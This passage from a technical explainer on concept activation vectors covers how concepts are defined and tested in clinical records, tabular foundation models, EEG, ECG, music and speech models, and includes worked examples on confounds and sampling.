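The clinical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with 47,296 adult patients and 70,770 features per hour. The network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUC of 0.798. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative for uncommon events, is listed as 0.491 in the main text and 0.446 in the supplement.

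Mincu and colleagues tested four concepts. "Kidney injury" was deliberately circular, to check that the method worked. "NSAIDs" represented a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, and "antibiotics" represented a bacterial infection. "Sex" contrasted women with men, although sex was not an input. For the last three concepts, every patient in both groups developed a kidney injury, so that the CAV would not simply represent the injury. They also matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and death in hospital, where applicable.

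The table shows how accurately linear classifiers separated the two groups on held-out examples from the last 24 hours of the window. Guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89% | 82% | 76% |
| NSAIDs | 80% | 66% | 60% |
| Antibiotics | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Sex | 49% | 50% | 51% |

Sensitivity to kidney injury was positive throughout, as expected for a circular concept. Antibiotics also influenced the predictions. NSAIDs had only a small effect, and the researchers could not tell whether the network hardly uses information about these drugs or the CAV represents it badly. The NSAID CAV was only about 55–65% accurate on other patients and time steps. Alignment with this CAV also rose shortly before the injury in control patients, who had not received NSAIDs, so the CAV may partly represent failing kidneys.

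Giving every patient in both groups the same outcome can also introduce a difference between them. Suppose that 20% of patients have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, whether or not they take NSAIDs. Without NSAIDs, the risk of kidney injury is 10% for patients without sepsis and 50% for those with it. With NSAIDs, the risks are 30% and 60%. Among patients with a kidney injury, the share with sepsis is then

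$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 33\%$$

with NSAIDs and 56% without them. A CAV for NSAIDs would point partly away from sepsis, although the two are unrelated in the hospital as a whole. Mincu and colleagues describe their concept as the difference between NSAIDs and all other causes of kidney injury, and an analyst should read the score that way.

The number of examples can be misleading too. For kidney injury, the 24-hour windows supplied 599 concept examples from only 81 hospital stays. If the activations from one stay have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, those 599 examples carry about as much information as

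$$\frac{599}{1 + (7.4 - 1) \times 0.8} \approx 98$$

independent ones, where 7.4 is the average number per stay. The analyst should also keep all the hours from one patient on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

Choosing among the three kinds of CAV was harder than on the synthetic data. Mincu and colleagues labelled every hour of a kidney-injury patient's stay as showing the concept. The CAV built from the moment of injury classified only about 30% of those hours that way, which they took as a sign of overfitting. But these patients arrived with normal kidneys, so a good CAV should not classify their first hours as showing an injury. Choosing the CAV that detects the concept throughout the stay could mean choosing one that represents the kind of patient who gets a kidney injury rather than the injury itself.

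The result for sex is inconclusive. The network may not encode sex, or the classifier may have missed it because the patients were too varied or the window was too short. Mincu and colleagues say that a CAV's failing the test does not prove the model ignores the concept.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that examples from a majority population may define a concept poorly for minority patients whose physiology differs. An analyst can check this by building a separate CAV from each group's examples and comparing the TCAV scores.

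### Models that read the whole table at once

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN take labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and make predictions without further training. A row's activations can therefore depend on the labelled rows supplied with it, so the choice of those rows can also affect a TCAV score.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) tested whether linear classifiers and similar probes could recover the coefficients of a function from TabPFN's activations. The probes worked well within a single fit but failed when applied to a different fit. They predicted coefficients rather than human concepts, but the result suggests that an analyst should not build a CAV with one set of labelled rows and use it with another.

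The choice of layer also matters more than usual. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured how accurately probes could predict the class from each layer. In TabPFNv2, average accuracy on 49 datasets stayed near chance for most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. In TabICLv2, accuracy was already 0.82 near the start, compared with 0.86 for the full model. A CAV from the middle of one network may therefore describe a much earlier stage of the computation than a CAV from the middle of another.

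Researchers have only begun to test which parts of these models affect the predictions. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes itself as the first known causal study of this kind. Some recent clinical work applies CAVs to text instead of tables. *ctELM* (2026) moves the embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts along CAVs for sex and age, generates new abstracts from the moved embeddings and checks which patients they describe.

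### When a simpler test is enough

Permutation importance, a common alternative for tables, measures how much worse the predictions get when one column's values are shuffled across rows. Shuffling only among rows that are similar in their other columns avoids most impossible combinations and, like matching, shows what information the column adds to the others.

| Concept | Simpler test | What TCAV can add |
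|---|---|---|
| One input column | Edit or shuffle the column | Which layers respond to it |
| A rule over a few columns | Compare matched rows on either side of the rule | Whether a layer encodes the rule |
| A column the model does not receive | Compare predictions between the groups | Whether the network infers it from other columns |
| A pattern across many columns and hours | Shuffle the whole group of columns, if the analyst can list them | A test of the pattern from examples alone |

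The last row is the best case for TCAV. Suppose a model's logit is half of a patient's creatinine level plus half of the urea level, two blood measurements that rise together when the kidneys fail. Shuffling either column disturbs only half of the effect. Moving along a CAV trained on patients with failing kidneys changes both measurements, so it captures the whole effect. An analyst could shuffle both columns in this example, but with 70,770 columns, it is easier for a doctor to pick out patients than to list every relevant column.

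Mincu and colleagues' comparison shows that feature rankings can be hard to use at that scale. They ranked the features once by removing each one and once by its gradient, and the two top-15 lists had little in common apart from urea and creatinine. Both are closely tied to the definition of kidney injury, so they don't tell a doctor what caused it. The top feature in the first list was a warming blanket. The researchers do not recommend one approach over the other, and they suggest using feature rankings to identify the measurements that contribute to a concept's effect.

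If the concept is a single column, editing that column directly is also a useful check on TCAV. If switching "Female" to "Male" hardly changes any prediction but the TCAV score for "female" is far from 0.5, the CAV probably reflects marital status, occupation or some other column that differs between the two groups.

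## Defining concepts for audio and physiological signals

A voice or brain recording is a long series of measurements, often hundreds or thousands per second, with no column for concepts like "angry" or "epileptic". An analyst can find every "Female" row in a table with one filter, but someone usually has to listen to a recording or read its trace to decide whether a concept is present and when it starts and ends.

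### Why signals are harder

A concept clip should be long enough to contain the whole concept, but not so long that it dilutes it. An epileptic spike lasts less than a tenth of a second, while the mood of a song may take minutes to develop. If the network averages its activations over the whole clip, a two-second event in a one-minute clip has a thirtieth of its full effect, just as averaging over a sentence's tokens dilutes a single adjective. The other 58 seconds may contain different events, which become part of the CAV.

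Overlapping signals also add together, so an analyst cannot remove the music behind laughter, or an eye blink during an EEG spike, as easily as they can grey out the background of a photograph. The recording carries traces of the speaker, instrument, microphone or electrode position as well.

Random clips may contain the concept. If those clips resemble the concept examples, they have the same effect as random pictures mixed into a concept set. The difference of means keeps its direction on average but becomes shorter, so sampling noise changes its direction more. Hospital recordings are especially likely to contain signs of illness, because doctors order them for patients with symptoms.

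A less obvious problem is that a rhythm can average out when its timing varies between clips. Suppose an activation follows a wave, $A\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$, whose starting point $\varphi$ differs randomly between clips. At any fixed moment, the average over many clips is zero, so the difference of means does not capture the rhythm. The squared activation, however, averages $A^2/2$. A CAV can therefore represent a rhythm only at a layer that responds to the rhythm's strength, rather than one that just follows its waveform.

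### Brain recordings defined in several ways

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, trained a network to classify one-minute EEG clips as normal or abnormal. They used 2,993 recordings from Temple University Hospital, and the network was 85.1% accurate on the test set. They then tested what affects the "abnormal" output, using concept examples from several sources:

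- Labelled events from other Temple recordings, including spikes and sharp waves, two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge, eye movements, artefacts and background activity.
- Events from 45 patients at their own hospital in Aachen, which an epilepsy specialist labelled in the same way. These recordings had too few periodic discharges to test.
- Frequency bands, made once by filtering real EEGs to keep a single band and once by generating artificial waves with random starting points and added noise.
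- The sex and age in the recordings' metadata, with "old" meaning at least 60 and "young" at most 30.

Each concept set had 75 examples, a third of them kept for validation. The researchers drew the sets 100 times, computed CAVs at the last four layers and averaged the TCAV scores. The references were the first minutes of recordings from other patients.

| Concept | Source of the examples | Result for "abnormal" |
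|---|---|---|
| Spikes and periodic discharges | Temple labels | Significant at all four layers |
| Spikes | Aachen labels | Consistently high scores |
| Eye movement, artefact, background | Temple labels | Not significant at the earlier layers, a few high scores at the last ones |
| Eye movement, artefact, background | Aachen labels | Low scores overall |
| Five frequency bands | Filtered EEGs | Only theta (4–7 Hz) and delta (1–3 Hz) significant |
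| Five frequency bands | Artificial waves | Only theta and delta significant |
| Sex | Metadata | No significant influence across layers |
| Age | Metadata | "Old" significant at earlier layers, "young" high at the last |

Brenner and colleagues conclude that the scores were consistent across their ways of defining concepts and matched medical expectations. The best evidence is that artificial waves and real EEG examples picked out the same two of the five frequency bands, even though the waves look little like a real EEG. The agreement between hospitals is also useful evidence, because the patients and the labelling differed.

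This is evidence that changing the examples doesn't always change the answer, but it is narrower than it seems. The two hospitals used the same labels, so the comparison tests whether one definition gives similar results with examples from a new source, not whether different people's definitions do. The metadata supplied different concepts, so their scores had no counterparts to be compared with. Linear classifiers could barely separate the sexes or the age groups, so the low scores for sex are as inconclusive as the result for sex in the kidney-injury study.

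For some concepts, the repeated draws also selected mostly the same examples each time. Temple had only 80 examples of spikes, so any two sets of 75 had at least 70 in common. One kind of periodic discharge had 718 examples, and two sets shared about eight on average. Stable scores for spikes therefore show consistency across different reference examples more than across different concept examples. The researchers reported the scores only in charts and did not calculate how much they changed when the source changed.

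The concept examples also differed from the references in length: each event clip was only as long as the event, while the references lasted a minute. The network averages any clip into 50 time positions, so at 150 measurements per second, each position covers 180 measurements of a one-minute clip but only six of a two-second one. A CAV for spikes could therefore partly represent short clips. Relative CAVs reduce this difference by contrasting the event types with one another, and the three epileptic concepts were still significant at every layer when relative CAVs were used.

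The relative CAVs changed the result for frequency bands. Theta remained significant throughout, delta no longer passed the test, and the other three bands had high scores at some layers. Delta could have failed only because a relative CAV subtracts the effect of the other bands, including theta, but this doesn't explain the high scores for the other three. In this network, choosing different references changed the conclusions about frequency more than replacing real EEGs with artificial waves did.

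### How long the window should be

In an earlier EEG study, *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) tested a seizure detector with fixed one-minute windows from the same collection of labelled events. They used at most 40 examples per concept and 50 random sets. The two kinds of periodic discharge had high scores at nearly all of the five layers tested, but spikes were significant only at the first.

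Brenner and colleagues object that events are often brief and that a long window can cover several of them. Dilution of brief events in long windows could explain why spikes had a weaker effect in the earlier study than periodic discharges, which recur throughout a window. But the two studies also use different networks that predict different things, so nobody has isolated the effect of window length. An analyst could do so by cutting windows of 2, 10 and 60 seconds around the same spikes and testing them on one network.

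Madsen and colleagues also defined concepts without any human labels. They estimated which area of the brain produced the activity in each four-second window, then assigned the window to the area whose activity in a given frequency band differed most from its usual level. For a network that recognises movements of the left fist, alpha activity in the right motor cortex had positive scores at all five layers. The left motor cortex had negative or insignificant scores, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side. The motor cortex scores are consistent with each side of the brain controlling the opposite hand.

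Their rule used the absolute size of the difference, so windows with unusually strong or unusually weak alpha activity could both become examples of the same concept. The two kinds of window may lie on opposite sides of the references and partly cancel, like the tigers and zebras in the earlier example. The positive score shows that the location matters to the network, but not whether more or less alpha activity favours "left fist". Using separate example sets for increases and decreases would show which does.

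### Heartbeats

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared regions and directions on a medical time series. Each input was a single heartbeat of 187 measurements from an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a small network classified it as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four categories that cardiologists use for abnormal beats: premature ventricular, supraventricular, fusion and unknown. TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the true share of beats in each category, compared with 0.74 for TCAV scores.

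With two classes and four concepts, each correlation uses eight class-concept pairs. In four of them the true share is zero, because a normal beat belongs to none of the abnormal categories. As with the digits and birds, the result measures detection, not whether the network uses the concepts. The "Unknown" category contains beats that fit no other category, so its examples may have nothing in common.

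Fusion beats made up only 0.7% of the training data. The researchers balanced the categories with SMOTE, which creates new examples by mixing existing ones, and took their concept examples from the balanced data. Mixing can distort a signal. If one beat has a peak of height 1 at step 60 and another has it at step 70, their average has two peaks of height 0.5, unlike either original. The researchers tested on real beats, which guards against a classifier that recognises only such mixtures, but they did not report how the scores change when the mixed examples are left out. These findings come from one small network, and in the ECG study of atrial fibrillation, four of nine results reversed after retraining.

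### Musical concepts from experts

Experts are often needed to recognise musical concepts and sometimes to produce them. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) tests a network that identifies which of 13 composers wrote a piano piece. The network's input is a piano roll (a grid that shows which keys are down at each moment) rather than sound. It was 93% accurate on 20-second excerpts.

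They built three concept sets of 30 excerpts, each about 25 seconds long:

- For "Alberti bass", a left-hand pattern of broken chords, a semi-professional pianist composed new excerpts and varied the key, speed and melody.
- For "difficult to play", they used a music publisher's difficulty ranking and took excerpts from several composers.
- For "contrapuntal texture", in which several independent melodies sound together, they used Bach fugues that the network had not seen in training.

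They contrasted each set with ten random sets from a collection of piano performances. The table lists the composers with significant results.

| Concept | Raises the composer's output | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
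| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

Many of these results make musical sense, but the researchers found the link between Alberti bass and Bach or Brahms surprising. They suggest the network may have responded to the simple harmony of the composed excerpts. The concept examples also differed from the references in other ways, since one pianist wrote all the examples and the references came from professional repertoire. The pianist could make better references by rewriting each excerpt with the same harmony and melody but plain chords in the left hand.

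The positive result for Bach and counterpoint is almost circular, because every concept example was by Bach. A CAV for "sounds like Bach" would give the same score. The classifiers separated the concept examples from the references with over 90% accuracy, and often perfectly, but they could have done that by recognising the composer. Using fugues by other composers would test whether counterpoint itself matters.

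The choice of layer may also limit these results. In a standard ResNet-50, the design they used, only averaging and a linear step follow the last convolutional layer. If they took the activations there, each CAV's score can only be 0 or 1, as in the scene classifier. The average over ten runs would then be the fraction of CAVs that favoured the composer, and would not reflect any variation between pieces.

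Foscarin and colleagues say that building concept sets takes a lot of time and musical expertise. They also tried an algorithm that groups similar excerpts, which a musician then names, but some groups were hard to name.

### Playlists as concept examples

Playlists offer far more examples with little effort. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022), in *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, treated each of 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer as a concept. The playlists averaged 75 tracks, with a 30-second preview of each. The researchers trained a CAV for every playlist on the activations of MusiCNN, a network for labelling music, and did the same with the tags of a commercial music library.

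| Source of the concepts | Number | Mean accuracy on held-out tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer playlists | 3,635 | 83.8% |
| Genre tags | 219 | 78.3% |
| Mood tags | 165 | 71.3% |

The study used the CAVs to arrange the concepts in a hierarchy but did not compute TCAV scores. It therefore shows that playlists can define detectable concepts, but not that a network uses those concepts to make a prediction.

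The failures show which concepts cannot be defined from recordings. The tracks on a film soundtrack, for example, may have only the film in common. MusiCNN also could not distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz, which differed mainly in the language of the singing. The researchers removed 192 playlists with accuracy below 70% and found that these concepts were unclear from the audio.

A CAV's accuracy on held-out tracks doesn't show whether a playlist's title describes its music. Several playlists called "City sounds", each named after a city, were close to 1960s music because of their curator's taste. The held-out tracks came from the same curator, so a CAV could score well by detecting that taste. With a collection of this size, an analyst could run a better test by taking playlists with the same title from different users, training a CAV on each and comparing their TCAV scores on one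 network.

### Speakers and speech

The easiest speech labels to obtain often describe the speaker. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined two networks that grade learners' spoken English, one from a transcript alone and the other from a transcript and the audio. The researchers labelled 1,657 speakers by first language, gender, age and proficiency, then measured the angle between each CAV and the gradient of the predicted grade.

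They found that a network can encode a concept that doesn't influence the grade, and that both encoding and influence depend on the network. When they learned the CAVs through a sparse autoencoder, classifiers detected the concepts more easily, but the measured effect on the grade weakened.

Speaker groups whose average grades differ need to be matched by grade. Women and men both averaged 3.69 out of 6, but the 135 Dutch speakers averaged 4.46 and everyone else 3.64. A CAV for "Dutch" can therefore partly represent higher proficiency, just as a CAV for "female" can partly represent marital status in census data. This can make the network look biased in favour of Dutch speakers. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who received the same grade from human examiners would remove most of this effect. For a second collection without speaker details, Labroo and colleagues inferred gender with a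 voice classifier, so the examples for that concept also include the classifier's mistakes.

If all the examples of a concept come from one speaker, the concept can capture that speaker's identity. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect accents, but its examples included only one Welsh speaker and one New Zealand speaker. The paper acknowledges that these classifiers partly mix accent with identity. For emotions, it used 500 clips each of happy, sad, angry and surprised speech from one dataset, and compared each set with the same 500 neutral clips from another dataset. The directions for all four emotions therefore also reflect differences between the two datasets' recordings. Using neutral clips from the same speakers and studio as the emotional clips would largely remove these differences.

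Software can measure some concepts directly. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) uses automatic measurements of pitch, loudness and other properties, and leaves out clips where a measurement would be unreliable, such as those with too little voiced sound. The paper relies on human labels for qualities such as vocal texture. The measurement software can also check newly generated speech, whereas human labels would need new listeners each time.

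*CoLMbo-SV* (2026) studies a system that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. As a useful safeguard, it tests its concept classifiers on speakers who were not in the training set. It found the ordinary TCAV score unusable for part of the system, because the gradient pointed in nearly the same direction for every input. A quarter of random directions scored below 0.05 and 30% scored above 0.95, so almost any concept would pass a test against them. The paper instead compares the magnitude of a concept's effect with the magnitudes for 200 random directions. It also warns that its concept sets for pitch and formants (the resonances that distinguish vowels) may partly represent the speaker's sex.

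The speech studies test particular systems, and none compares concept sets that different people collected. For general sounds, such as alarms or engines, there seems to be no TCAV study that varies the concept examples at all.

### A worked definition of vibrato

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether vibrato, a regular wavering of pitch often about six times a second, matters to a network's "opera" output. Using opera arias as concept examples and random music as references would make the test circular. Even with a mixed collection, if more of the concept examples than of the references are sung, the CAV also represents the difference between voices and instruments.

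A better set consists of pairs of recordings. A musician plays or sings the same note twice at the same loudness, once steadily and once with vibrato. The analyst takes a two-second clip from the middle of each note, which is long enough for about 12 cycles of vibrato and leaves out the start, where vibrato may not have begun. A clip of a tenth of a second would contain less than one cycle and could sound like a slide. If the network needs longer inputs, the analyst pads both clips in a pair the same way.

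Recording ten notes from each of six sources, such as violin, cello, flute, oboe, trumpet and soprano, in two rooms with different microphones gives 120 pairs. The analyst trains the CAV on five sources (100 pairs) and tests it on the sixth (20 pairs), repeating this until each source has been held out once. An accuracy of 85% on the 40 clips from one held-out source has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%, so a single round gives only a rough estimate. A second listener should also label the clips without knowing which version is which.

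The pairs control for the instrument, the note and the room, but not for everything that accompanies vibrato. On a flute, for instance, the loudness wavers too. Further clips can show what the CAV represents.

| Test clip | Result if the CAV represents vibrato | What the opposite result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrato on an unseen instrument | Concept present | It depends on the instruments used |
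| Steady pitch with wavering loudness | Concept absent | It represents any regular wavering |
| A trill between two notes | Concept absent | It represents any fast change of pitch |
| Vibrato through a new microphone | Concept present | It depends on the recording conditions |

Once the CAV passes these tests, the analyst can compute the TCAV score on opera recordings, then compute it again with a CAV trained on the sung pairs alone and another trained on the instrumental pairs alone. If only the sung pairs give a high score, the network may represent a singer's vibrato differently from a violinist's, and the analyst should report the result for sung vibrato only.

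### Synthetic or recorded examples

Software could create the same pairs from a single steady recording by changing its pitch over time:

$$f(t) = f_0 \cdot 2^{(c/1200)\sin(2\pi r t)}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the original pitch, $r$ is the number of cycles per second and $c$ is the depth in cents, or hundredths of a semitone. With $f_0 = 440$ Hz, $c = 50$ and $r = 6$, the pitch moves between about 427 and 453 Hz six times a second. The analyst knows the exact rate and depth, can produce as many pairs as needed, and can check whether deeper vibrato moves the activations further along the CAV.

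The software may leave faint distortions, so the steady version should go through it too, with $c = 0$. The software can't reproduce the rest of a musician's vibrato, including the changes in loudness and tone. A network might therefore respond to the regular change of pitch that synthetic pairs define but not to the performers' vibrato that recorded pairs define, or the reverse.

The agreement between filtered EEGs and artificial waves shows that synthetic examples can lead to the same conclusion as real ones, but only for frequency bands in one network. To check this for vibrato, the analyst would need to train one CAV on recorded pairs and another on synthetic pairs, test each on the other kind, and compare their TCAV scores for opera. If the recorded pairs give a high score and the synthetic pairs give one near the random average, the network probably responds more to the accompanying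 changes in loudness or tone than to the pitch.
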